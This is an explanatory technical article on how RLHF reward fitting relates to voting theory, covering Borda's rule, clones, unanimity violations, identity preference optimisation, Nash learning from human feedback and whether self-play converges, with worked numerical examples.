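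Small changes in opinion can also change the model's answer. If two percentage points of the population move from the second group to the first, the groups become 42%, 33% and 25%, and A overtakes B. The majority preference in each of the three pairs stays the same, but without a KL penalty, the model switches from always answering B to always answering A.

This gives labelers a reason to lie about their preferences. The first group likes A best. If a quarter of its members, or 10% of the population, pretend to rank B last, B's average against the other two responses falls from 55% to 50% while A's stays at 52.5%, so A wins. If the whole group does this, C wins, which is the result they like least. Siththaranjan and colleagues point to this incentive, which follows from results in voting theory, as a weakness of RLHF.

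Borda's rule can overturn a majority even when the preferences contain no cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) describes five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Borda's rule gives a colour one point each time a person ranks another colour below it, so red gets 7, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although three of the five people rank blue first, which makes blue the Condorcet winner.

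### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. The model is then fitted as if every preference probability above one half were 1 and every one below it were 0. If all pairs are equally common, a response's Borda score becomes the share of its opponents that it beats. This is Copeland's rule, which ranks options by their number of pairwise wins. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) recommends this change because it guarantees that a Condorcet winner gets the highest score. In the colour example, blue comes first because it beats both rivals.

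In the three-group example, each response beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three get equal fitted rewards. The trained policy is therefore identical to the reference policy at every $\beta$. That is less arbitrary than choosing B, but the model has learned nothing from the comparisons. Majority labels also discard the size of each majority. A pair that divides people 51 to 49 should have a reward gap of 0.04, but with a label of 1, minimizing the loss widens the gap indefinitely unless a cycle or a penalty on the scores prevents it.

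Xiao and colleagues also use this result to explain why standard RLHF works well in practice. In most datasets each pair gets only one label, so every recorded preference probability is already 0 or 1. They prove that the fit then gives the highest score to the Condorcet winner, if there is one.

However, this is the winner in the recorded labels, and it can differ from the winner in the population. Suppose a different randomly chosen person labels each pair in the colour example. Red beats both rivals in the data 40% of the time, blue does so 36% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24% of the time. Single labels therefore slightly favour red, as Borda's rule does. A reward network that has to score new responses also can't memorise each pair separately. It has to predict many people's labels on similar pairs at once, which brings it back towards an average.

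### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often produce the same answer in slightly different words. In voting theory, such copies are called clones, and adding them can change the winner under Borda's rule. Suppose developers add a paraphrase of B to the three-group example and sample all four responses equally often. The two versions of B now make up half the data, as in the middle row of the earlier table, so A wins even though nobody's preferences have changed.

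Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit has this problem even when the copy is arbitrarily close to the original. Their remedy is to give each response a weight, $w(y)$, for how much of the space of possible responses it represents. They turn each response into a point using an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts near each other. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. The loss becomes

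$$\mathcal{L}_w(r) = -\sum_{y,z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y\succ z)\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2.$$

In one of their examples, the space is a square, and responses at three of its corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a fourth response is added close to the third, the third's weight drops to 0.025 and the new response gets 0.395, while the other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The weighted fit ranks responses by their average win rate under these weights. In the three-group example, if the two versions of B share a weight of one third, B wins again.

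Procaccia and colleagues tried both methods on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who differed in how much they wanted to read about food, art and romance. Under the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward, but art overtook it when the researchers added near-copies to the dataset. The weighted fit gave roughly the same rewards with and without the near-copies.

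The experiment shows that the problem can occur, but the researchers built the dataset to produce it and don't claim to know how common it is. The repair also relies on the embedding, because Procaccia and colleagues assume that people value two responses almost equally whenever their points are close together. Adding "not" to a sentence about a drug's safety may hardly move its point, even though it reverses the advice. Halpern and colleagues write that developers have to decide what counts as close, though they no longer have to find every duplicate.

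### Overruling a unanimous population

An unrestricted fit never goes against a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers response A to response B, then anyone who prefers B to a third response C must also prefer A to C, so A has a higher Borda score. But real reward models produce every score from one set of parameters, and this restriction can break the guarantee.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study linear rewards, which are weighted sums of a response's features. They prove that a linear reward fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss, or most other convex losses, can rank one response above another even when everyone in the population prefers the second.

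*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows the cause with an example that has a single voter and a limit on the total size of the weights. The table below adapts this example, labelling the two features detail and clarity. The voter gives detail a weight of 0.5 and clarity a weight of 1.

| Answer | Detail | Clarity | Reader's score | Fitted score |
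|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short, edited | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | −0.01 |

The reader likes the long answer best and prefers the edited short answer to the original. Two of the three comparisons involve the long answer, and the fit can predict both most confidently by putting nearly all its weight on detail. The two short answers are so alike that ranking them in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the loss, so the fit puts the edited answer last.

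With several voters, no explicit limit on the weights is necessary. When people disagree about a pair, a large gap in either direction is very costly for the comparisons that went the other way, so disagreement keeps the weights small. Ge and colleagues' proof uses two groups with opposite rankings of three responses, plus a near-copy of each response. Both groups prefer one of the copies to its original, but the disputed pairs determine the weights and the fit reverses the unanimous pair. (The published proof contains an incorrect parameter value, which later authors say is easy to correct.)

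Majority labels don't solve this problem. Ge and colleagues prove that any linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority must sometimes contradict a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy extend this result to two more flexible kinds of reward, polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of any fixed width with bounded parameters. These proofs fix the reward's flexibility first and then construct a set of responses on which it fails, so they don't establish how often a large reward model makes such mistakes. The linear analysis also holds features fixed, whereas many reward models learn them during training.

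*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's excess loss into two parts. The first comes from treating different responses as the same, and it shrinks as the features become richer. The second comes from preferences that no set of scores can fit, and it tends to grow, because richer features separate responses and reveal that preferences among them form cycles. In tests on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest with a medium number of features. In principle, richer features can't make the best possible fit worse, since they still allow every score that the coarser ones did, so a higher total must come from how the reward was trained or constrained.

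### Enforcing unanimity and majority rule

Ge and colleagues propose a replacement rule that builds a ranking from the top down. At each position, it picks the response with the most pairwise wins, considering only responses that a linear reward could place there without overruling a unanimous preference. The rule follows the majority's ranking whenever one exists and a linear reward can express it. But it assumes that a linear reward can reproduce each person's ranking, and it replaces the usual loss with a long series of small optimisation problems.

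Hollender and Kraiczy look for a less drastic change, keeping the loss and changing the data. They prove, under some further assumptions, that a linear fit respects unanimity if the differences between compared responses point evenly in all directions and have equal length. No real dataset meets this condition, but the result suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing or reweighting comparisons. Even then, the fit can go against a consistent majority ranking. They also argue that unanimity matters most when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, because large groups of people rarely agree on everything.

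Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, instead add a separate correction to each response's linear score. They search for the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops enough of them to break it. In the three-group example it must drop one, and dropping the narrowest majority, C over A, would leave the ranking A, B, C.

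The corrections exist only for responses in the dataset, so a deployed reward model must score new responses with the linear part alone. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each comparison that the linear part gets wrong. On a dataset that records each annotator's labels, the resulting reward violated 16.12% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than a linear Bradley-Terry fit.

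### The case for Borda's rule

Voting theorists disagree about whether Borda's rule is a mistake. It rewards responses that most people find acceptable and penalises those that many people dislike. In the colour example, everyone ranks red first or second, while two of the five people rank blue last. In the three-group example, B is the last choice of 25% of people, compared with 35% for A and 40% for C. If a chatbot has to give everyone the same answer, the one with the fewest strong objections could be a reasonable choice. The usual complaint, which Halpern and colleagues repeat, is that Borda's rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

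*Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2025) defends Borda's rule more formally. Kenneth Arrow's independence condition requires that society's choice between two options depend only on how people rank those two. Maskin argues that this is too strict because it rules out any information about how strongly people feel. Someone who ranks many options between two others may well care more about the difference between those two than someone who ranks them next to each other. Maskin relaxes the condition just enough to allow for this, and proves that Borda's rule is the only voting rule that satisfies the relaxed condition along with several standard ones.

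The argument is weaker for language models than for elections, since the options ranked between two responses are whatever the model generated. Ten paraphrases of a mediocre answer would make everyone's preferences between responses ranked above and below it look stronger. Sampling also affects average usefulness. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) finds that RLHF comes close to the best achievable average when the sampled responses represent the model's actual output well, a result relevant to the later comparison of objectives by utility.

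When people largely agree, the choice of rule makes little difference. With three equally common responses, a response that more than two-thirds of people prefer to each of the others always has the highest Borda score. Blue had only 60% against each rival. For $n$ responses the threshold is $(n-1)/n$, which is over 98% for 64 responses, but a threshold that high is needed only for the worst possible arrangement of the other preferences. In Hosseini and colleagues' tests with an AI judge, the response with the highest Borda score was usually also the Condorcet winner, even among 64 responses.

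## What does it mean to train toward a Nash equilibrium of preferences?

A Bradley-Terry fit favours the response that does best on average against the other responses in the comparison data. Nash learning instead looks for a policy that no other policy beats. Identity preference optimisation, a simpler objective, drops the Bradley-Terry model but still compares the policy against a fixed opponent.

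### A fixed opponent

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced identity preference optimisation, or IPO. It maximises the policy's win rate against a fixed distribution of responses, $\mu$, which is usually the source of the comparison data:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,z\sim\mu}\big[P(y \succ z)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

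For any one response, the average of $P(y \succ z)$ over $\mu$ is its Borda score. IPO is therefore standard RLHF with the Borda score as the reward, and its solution has the same form as before:

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\text{Borda}(y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

In the three-group example, with all three responses equally common, IPO converges on B as the penalty shrinks, just as the Bradley-Terry fit does. At $\beta = 0.025$ it gives A, B and C probabilities of 33%, 65% and 2%, the same as the Bradley-Terry policy at $\beta = 0.1$. The two values of $\beta$ differ by a factor of four because, when preferences are close to even, a gap in reward is about four times the matching gap in win rate. How often each response appears in the data also affects IPO in the same way as it affects the Bradley-Terry fit.

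IPO behaves differently from DPO when all the labels for a pair agree. The reward gap under Bradley-Terry then grows without limit, so DPO's optimum gives the losing response zero probability, however large $\beta$ is. Such pairs are common because most datasets have only one label per pair. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF is less affected in practice because its reward models underfit.

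Win rates can't exceed 1, so the penalty in IPO always has some effect. Write $h_\pi$ for how much more the policy has raised the winner's log-probability than the loser's, relative to the reference policy. The loss for one comparison is

$$\Big(h_\pi(y_w, y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the winner's and loser's log-probabilities, measured relative to the reference policy, widens, but IPO's loss rises again once the gap passes $1/(2\beta)$. If the two responses are equally common and the labels are unanimous, the gap under IPO settles at exactly $1/(2\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, this makes the winner about 148 times as likely as the loser if the reference policy gave them equal probability.

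### Letting the opponent adapt

A policy can win most comparisons on average and still lose badly to one opponent. B wins 53.3% of comparisons against an even mix of the three responses but only 35% against A. The best reply to A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A, so training against the latest winner would cycle through the three without settling.

Nash learning judges a policy by its result against the opponent that does best against it. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, write the objective as

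$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi'), \qquad P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big].$$

Training toward a Nash equilibrium of preferences means seeking the equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is its policy's win rate against the other's. At equilibrium, neither player can raise its win rate by changing its policy while the other player's policy stays the same.

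John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that an equilibrium exists. In a finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss and both may randomise, the first player can secure some expected payoff, and the second can prevent the first from getting more. Here both players have the same options and their win rates sum to 1, so that payoff must be a win rate of one half. Some policy therefore wins at least half the time against every opponent.

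This result requires randomising. In the three-group example, always answering A guarantees only 40%, because the opponent can answer C. Always answering B guarantees 35%, and always answering C guarantees 25%. A language model needs no extra mechanism to randomise, since its policy is already a probability distribution.

### Where the idea came from

Voting theorists call this solution a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over the options that no other distribution beats on average. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) credit Peter Fishburn with the general version, which he proposed in 1984. Germain Kreweras had proposed a version in 1965 that used only the direction of each majority, not its size. Several other researchers rediscovered that version in the 1990s.

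Machine-learning researchers came to this idea through work on search engines. A search engine can mix the results of two ranking methods on one page to test which method's links people prefer. In the "dueling bandits" problem, an algorithm must find the best option from a series of such comparisons. Most earlier work assumed that one option would beat all the others. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) dropped this assumption and looked for a randomised choice that beats or ties every option, called the von Neumann winner. It also let the best choice depend on context, such as the user or the query, much as a language model's answer depends on the prompt.

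Munos and colleagues applied the idea to language models, replacing the reward model with a preference model. A preference model reads a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. Unlike a single score per response, its outputs can form a cycle. With enough data and a good enough fit, they also don't depend on how often each response appears in the data. In a test on summaries, the preference model agreed with human raters about 78% of the time, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size. This small gain may not have come from representing cycles.

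*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) used the same solution under the name "minimax winner" and tested it on simulated control tasks. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* later made the link to voting theory explicit by proving that the target of Nash learning is a maximal lottery.

### Solving the three-group example

Suppose the policy answers A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. To be unbeatable, it must win at least half the time against each response:

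$$\begin{aligned}
\text{against A:}\quad & 0.50a + 0.35b + 0.60c \ge 0.5\\
\text{against B:}\quad & 0.65a + 0.50b + 0.25c \ge 0.5\\
\text{against C:}\quad & 0.40a + 0.75b + 0.50c \ge 0.5
\end{aligned}$$

There is no need to check mixtures of responses, because the win rate against a mixture is an average of these three.

Since $a + b + c = 1$, we can subtract half of that sum from each line. The first line becomes $0.10c \ge 0.15b$, so $c$ is at least 1.5 times $b$. The second becomes $0.15a \ge 0.25c$, so $a$ is at least 5/3 times $c$, and therefore at least 2.5 times $b$. The third becomes $0.25b \ge 0.10a$, so $a$ is at most 2.5 times $b$. All three must then hold with equality, and the only solution is

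$$a = 0.5, \qquad b = 0.2, \qquad c = 0.3.$$

Every response ties against this policy. Against A, for example, the policy wins 0.25 + 0.07 + 0.18 = 0.5 of the time.

In any cycle of three responses, each response's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Here, B beats C by 50 points, so A gets 50%. C beats A by 20 points, so B gets 20%. A beats B by 30 points, so C gets 30%. The percentages equal the margins in this example because the margins happen to sum to 100.

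If the three groups make up shares $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ of the population, and none is a majority, the solution is

$$a = 1 - 2g_3, \qquad b = 1 - 2g_1, \qquad c = 1 - 2g_2.$$

A small change in the groups therefore causes only a small change in the policy. The table compares this with the Bradley-Terry choice when all pairs are equally common and there is no KL penalty.

| Group sizes | A | B | C | Bradley-Terry choice |
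|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 35%, 25% | 50% | 20% | 30% | B |
| 42%, 33%, 25% | 50% | 16% | 34% | A |
| 49%, 30%, 21% | 58% | 2% | 40% | A |
| 51%, 29%, 20% | 100% | 0% | 0% | A |

Between the first two rows, the Bradley-Terry policy switches completely, while the equilibrium moves only four percentage points from B to C. Munos and colleagues make the same comparison with three types of people in nearly equal numbers, and find that the reward-based policy switches between two responses while the equilibrium barely moves.

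The last row shows that the policy can also change abruptly. When the first group passes half the population, most people prefer A to C, the cycle ends, and C's probability drops from about 40% to zero. At exactly half, A and C tie and there are many equilibria. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) shows that preferences with more than one maximal lottery are a negligible exception, but near a tie, a small error in one estimated preference probability can still change the policy a lot.

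### What the equilibrium guarantees

If a response is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium policy always gives that response, because a policy that sometimes answered differently would lose to one that always gives it. This property is called Condorcet consistency, and the Bradley-Terry fit lacks it. In the earlier colour example, Nash learning chooses blue instead of red.

Liu and colleagues prove the converse when there are no exact ties. A single response can be an equilibrium only if it is a Condorcet winner, because otherwise some rival would beat it. So the policy mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, and it then mixes at least three.

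Liu and colleagues prove a broader guarantee, called Smith consistency, that an equilibrium gives no probability to any response outside the Smith set. The Smith set is the smallest non-empty set of responses whose members each beat every response outside it. In the three-group example, it contains all three responses, and a fourth response that lost to all of them would be outside it.

To see why, suppose a policy gives a response outside the set with probability $q$, where $q$ is between 0 and 1. Let a rival copy the policy but leave out those responses. When the original answers from inside the set, the two policies tie on average. When it answers from outside, the rival wins more than half the time. The original therefore loses overall and can't be an equilibrium. (A policy that only ever answered from outside would lose to any member of the set.)

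Some members of the Smith set may still get zero probability. Liu and colleagues give an example in which four responses form a cycle, but the equilibrium gives a probability of one third to each of three and zero to the fourth. The fourth beats one of those three and loses to the other two, so it wins only 44% of the time against the mixture.

Near-duplicates also distort the result less than under Borda's rule. If developers add a paraphrase of B that everyone ranks next to the original, the two versions share B's 20%, while A and C keep 50% and 30%.

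Brandl and Brandt show that maximal lotteries are the only rule, under some mild technical conditions, with both of the following properties:

- **Population-consistency:** if two groups of people would each choose the same lottery, the combined group may choose it too.
- **Composition-consistency:** near-copies share the probability of the original according to how they fare against each other, and other options are unaffected.

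Population-consistency holds because a lottery that does at least as well as every rival in both groups also does so in the combined group. Swamy and colleagues point out that this matters when developers reuse and merge preference datasets. Brandl and Brandt also prove that no rule without lotteries can both satisfy population-consistency and leave other options unaffected by clones. Their uniqueness theorem assumes an infinite supply of possible options, and with a finite supply, other rules can also qualify.

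*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) says that Nash learning also gives some protection against dishonest labelers, but the three-group example shows that this protection is incomplete. Under Borda's rule, a quarter of the first group could make A win by pretending to rank B last. Under Nash learning, the same lie would hurt them, because A would fall from 50% to 37.5% and C, which they like least, would rise from 30% to 37.5%. But if they instead pretended to prefer B to A, they would do better than by telling the truth, because A would rise to 62.5% and C would fall to 12.5%.

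### Changing the payoff

The game can use a payoff other than the win rate. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) replace $P(y \succ y')$ with $\Psi(P(y \succ y'))$ and ask which functions $\Psi$ keep the guarantees. They assume that no two responses tie, and their second and third results also require $\Psi$ to be continuous at one half.

| Guarantee | Condition on $\Psi$ |
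|---|---|
| A Condorcet winner gets all the probability | $\Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac12)$ for $t < \tfrac12$, and $\Psi(t) \ge \Psi(\tfrac12)$ for $t \ge \tfrac12$ |
| The policy also mixes whenever there is no Condorcet winner | The first part above, and $\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) \ge 2\Psi(\tfrac12)$ |
| The policy stays in the Smith set | The first part above, and $\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) = 2\Psi(\tfrac12)$ |

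The equality in the last row means that whatever one player gains on a comparison, the other loses, so the game treats both players alike. Many functions satisfy it. They keep the policy in the Smith set but can produce quite different mixtures, as the three-group example shows:

| Payoff | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference probability | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Log-odds, $\log\frac{t}{1-t}$ | 52% | 19% | 29% |
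| Direction of the majority only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Cube of the winning margin | 78% | 5% | 17% |

The third row is Kreweras's version. The general theorem doesn't cover it because its payoff jumps at one half, but Shi and colleagues show separately that it is Smith consistent. According to Brandl and Brandt, cubing the margins preserves composition-consistency but not population-consistency, so the original payoff is arguably the natural choice.

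The log-odds payoff connects the game to standard RLHF. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ are $r(y) - r(y')$. The average payoff is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi'}[r(y')].$$

The opponent controls only the second term, so the best policy is always the one with the highest average reward, which is the goal of standard RLHF without the KL penalty. If the preferences contain cycles, no such $r$ exists, but the game still has a Smith-consistent solution. Shi and colleagues therefore call it a natural generalisation of RLHF. However, the game still has the problem that led to IPO, because a unanimous preference has infinite log-odds.

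The conditions also show how accurate a preference model needs to be. Errors in the model distort the game's payoffs, but the equilibrium is still the Condorcet winner, if one exists, as long as the model identifies the majority's choice in every pair and scores any response against itself as a tie. To guarantee Smith consistency, the model's estimates for each pair must also sum to 1 across the two orders. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use don't ensure this. Position bias in an AI judge would break the condition, but averaging its judgments over both orders restores it.

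### What the KL penalty does

As in standard RLHF, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Munos and colleagues apply it to both players:

$$P_\beta(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The best reply to a fixed opponent has the same form as IPO's solution. At equilibrium the policy is the best reply to itself, so

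$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{P(y \succ \pi^*)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $P(y \succ \pi^*)$ is the win rate of $y$ against the policy's own responses. The next table applies both methods to the three-group example. The reference policy gives the responses equal probability, as does IPO's fixed opponent.

| $\beta$ | IPO: A, B, C | Nash learning: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
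| 1 | 34%, 34%, 32% | 34%, 34%, 32% |
| 0.1 | 37%, 44%, 19% | 44%, 32%, 24% |
| 0.01 | 16%, 84%, 0% | 51%, 21%, 28% |
| No penalty | 0%, 100%, 0% | 50%, 20%, 30% |

With a strong penalty, both policies stay close to the reference and are almost identical. They differ more as the penalty weakens, because IPO optimizes against the same opponent throughout, while the Nash policy is optimized against its own responses. The penalty can also change the order of the responses. For example, B is more likely than C at $\beta = 0.1$ but less likely without a penalty.

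The penalty guarantees a single equilibrium, even when some responses tie. Munos and colleagues' proof relies on the symmetry of the game. Suppose $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ were both equilibria. Taking logarithms of the formula above for each, subtracting one from the other and averaging the result over $\pi_1 - \pi_2$ gives

$$P(\pi_1 \succ \pi_1) - P(\pi_1 \succ \pi_2) - P(\pi_2 \succ \pi_1) + P(\pi_2 \succ \pi_2) = \beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_2) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_1)\big].$$

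On the left, each policy scores one half against itself and the two middle terms sum to 1, so the total is zero. Both divergences on the right must then be zero, so the policies are the same.

The penalty that makes the equilibrium unique also makes the earlier guarantees hold only approximately. If 75% of people prefer one of two responses and the reference policy gives them equal probability, the preferred response gets 92% at $\beta = 0.1$ instead of 100%. Any response that the reference policy can produce keeps some probability, even if it is outside the Smith set. The result also depends on how often the reference policy produces each response, although the preference model had removed the dependence on how often responses appear in the data.

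With a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, Nash learning and standard RLHF can disagree even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Munos and colleagues show this with three responses whose rewards are 0, $\log 9$ and $\log 2$. They consider only policies that give the first response twice as often as the second, which imitates a strong pull toward a reference policy with those proportions. A mixture of just the first two responses earns an average reward of 0.73, and always giving the third earns 0.69, so standard RLHF chooses the mixture. Nash learning chooses the third response, because people prefer it to a draw from the mixture 50.5% of the time. The methods disagree because the second response's high reward raises the mixture's average a lot, but each comparison it wins counts as only one win.

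### Is it acceptable to answer at random?

Someone who asks the three-group model the same question twice may get two different answers. The mixture in the example also doesn't clearly serve people better than a fixed answer would. It gives the average person their first choice 34.5% of the time and their last choice equally often, while always answering B would give 35% of people their first choice and only 25% their last.

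Defenders of randomising usually argue that a deterministic policy has to break the cycle somehow. Swamy and colleagues argue that reward models break it according to noise in the data, and that a tiny difference in reward can then determine every answer. They add that randomising avoids consistently leaving the same large part of the population unhappy. *Jackpot!* makes a similar point about a cycle in which one third of people hold each of three rankings. Borda's rule ties all three responses, so chance in training would decide which one the model gives.

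For a perfectly balanced cycle, this defence is hard to answer. Nothing in the preferences singles out one response, so a rule that treats all people and all responses alike can't pick just one. The defence is weaker for the three-group example, where the majorities differ in size. A developer could choose B for its average record, or A because its worst defeat is the narrowest. Neither reason is arbitrary in the way noise is, but they lead to different answers. Whichever response the developer picks, a majority would still prefer a particular alternative.

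The randomised policy ties with every rival before it draws a response, but whichever answer it draws, a majority would still have preferred another. If it draws A, 60% of people would rather have had C. The guarantee therefore means more for a chatbot that answers many people than for a single decision that affects everyone, such as the wording of a public notice.

The policy also mixes only where there is no Condorcet winner. If most people prefer a correct answer to every wrong one, Nash learning without a penalty always gives the correct answer, though it may vary the wording if several wordings form a cycle. Mixing keeps several answers in use, which Liu and colleagues see as a way to preserve minority preferences, but the probabilities need not match the share of people who favour each answer. In the three-group example, B is the favourite of 35% of people, but the policy chooses it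 20% of the time.

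## Do training algorithms reach the equilibrium?

Finding the equilibrium of the three-group example took three inequalities. A language model has far too many possible responses for that, so a training algorithm has to estimate win rates from samples and adjust the policy gradually. It needs a source of preference probabilities and an update rule that converges to the equilibrium, whereas some of the most natural update rules circle around it.

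### Where the preference probabilities come from

The most direct source is a preference model, which evaluates two responses together. Munos and colleagues suggest starting with a language model that picks the better one, then training it further on human choices. Developers who skip this further training are using an AI judge.

A preference model takes a lot of compute to run. Comparing 64 responses with one another takes 2,016 evaluations, whereas a reward model needs only 64. A preference model can also show position bias, even after training on pairs in random order.

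Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with a preference embedding, which gives each response a short list of numbers instead of one score. In the simplest version a response $y$ gets two numbers, $(v_1, v_2)$, and the log-odds that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ are

$$s(y \succ y') = v_1 v_2' - v_2 v_1'.$$

Swapping the responses only changes the sign of the score, a property called skew-symmetry, so the probabilities for the two orders sum to 1. If we draw each response as an arrow from the origin, the score is the product of the two lengths and the sine of the angle from the first arrow to the second. So each response beats those up to half a turn anticlockwise from it, and three arrows spaced around a circle form a cycle. If every response has the same second number, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

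The arrows A = (1, 0), B = (−1.07, 0.62) and C = (−1.07, −0.41) reproduce all three percentages in the three-group example. For more complicated preferences, the model uses more pairs of numbers and adds up their scores. Zhang and colleagues prove that enough pairs can represent any preferences among a finite set of responses. Their trained version fixes every arrow's length at 1 and weights each pair of numbers according to the prompt. With lengths fixed, fitting the three-group example exactly takes four numbers per response.

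They tested the embedding on cycles constructed from UltraFeedback, which rates each response separately for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. It predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly on all four sets of cycles, while a Bradley-Terry model scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. No set of scores can get more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so Bradley-Terry could have achieved at most about 67%. Because the test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs, the result shows that the embedding can represent a cycle, but not that it would detect one in new prompts.

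The embedding's advantage is smaller on ordinary preference data. On RewardBench, it beat Bradley-Terry by 82.3% to 74.9% when both used a 2-billion-parameter model, but by only 91.9% to 90.6% with an 8-billion-parameter model. When *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on the newer RewardBench 2, the embedding was half a point ahead with the small model and level with the large one.

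Huang and colleagues also found a weakness in the embedding. With two numbers per response, no response can beat every member of a cycle, because the members' arrows point all the way around the circle and a response beats only those within half a turn. Longer embeddings can handle some of these cases, but at any fixed length there is some cycle that leaves no room for a response that beats all its members. Their remedy is to add an ordinary reward:

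$$s(y \succ y') = \underbrace{r(y) - r(y')}_{\text{ranking}} + \underbrace{s_{\text{cyc}}(y \succ y')}_{\text{cycles}}.$$

The second term is a preference embedding with a bounded score, so a response with a high enough reward beats all the others, even if those form cycles. This hybrid scored about one point higher on RewardBench 2 than the better of the other two models, at both sizes. In theory the embeddings should average to zero, but in one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the cyclic term had also learned part of the ranking.

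### Why self-play circles the equilibrium

In self-play, the policy competes against a copy of itself. The simplest update multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends on how often the response beats the current policy:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t)\big).$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how far the policy moves. The next table shows this rule applied to the three-group example with $\eta = 10$, starting from equal probabilities. The last column gives the win rate of the best opponent, which would be 50% at equilibrium.

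| Policy | A | B | C | Best opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 53% |
| After 4 updates | 88% | 6% | 6% | 57% |
| After 9 updates | 12% | 2% | 86% | 70% |
| After 13 updates | 5% | 94% | 1% | 64% |
| Average of all 14 policies | 39% | 29% | 32% | 52% |
| Equilibrium | 50% | 20% | 30% | 50% |

The policy keeps moving toward the best reply to whichever response is currently common, and each loop is wider than the last.

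Smaller steps only slow this down. Taking logarithms of the update gives $\log \pi_{t+1}(y) - \log \pi_t(y) = \eta P(y \succ \pi_t) - \log Z$, where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The equilibrium policy $\pi^*$ and the current policy $\pi_t$ both win exactly half the time against $\pi_t$, so averaging the right side over either of them gives the same number. Setting the two averages of the left side equal yields

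$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\|\pi_{t+1}).$$

Every update therefore increases the distance from the equilibrium by the size of the update. The argument assumes that each response has positive probability at equilibrium, as in the example. If there is a Condorcet winner, self-play with small enough steps converges to it. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same failure for a large class of standard learning algorithms, some of which behave chaotically.

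### Averaging the policies

The average of the 14 policies in the table is much closer to equilibrium than the last one. A response's win rate against the average policy is the average of its win rates against the individual policies, and no response keeps winning for long. With small enough steps, the average converges to the equilibrium even though the individual policies keep circling.

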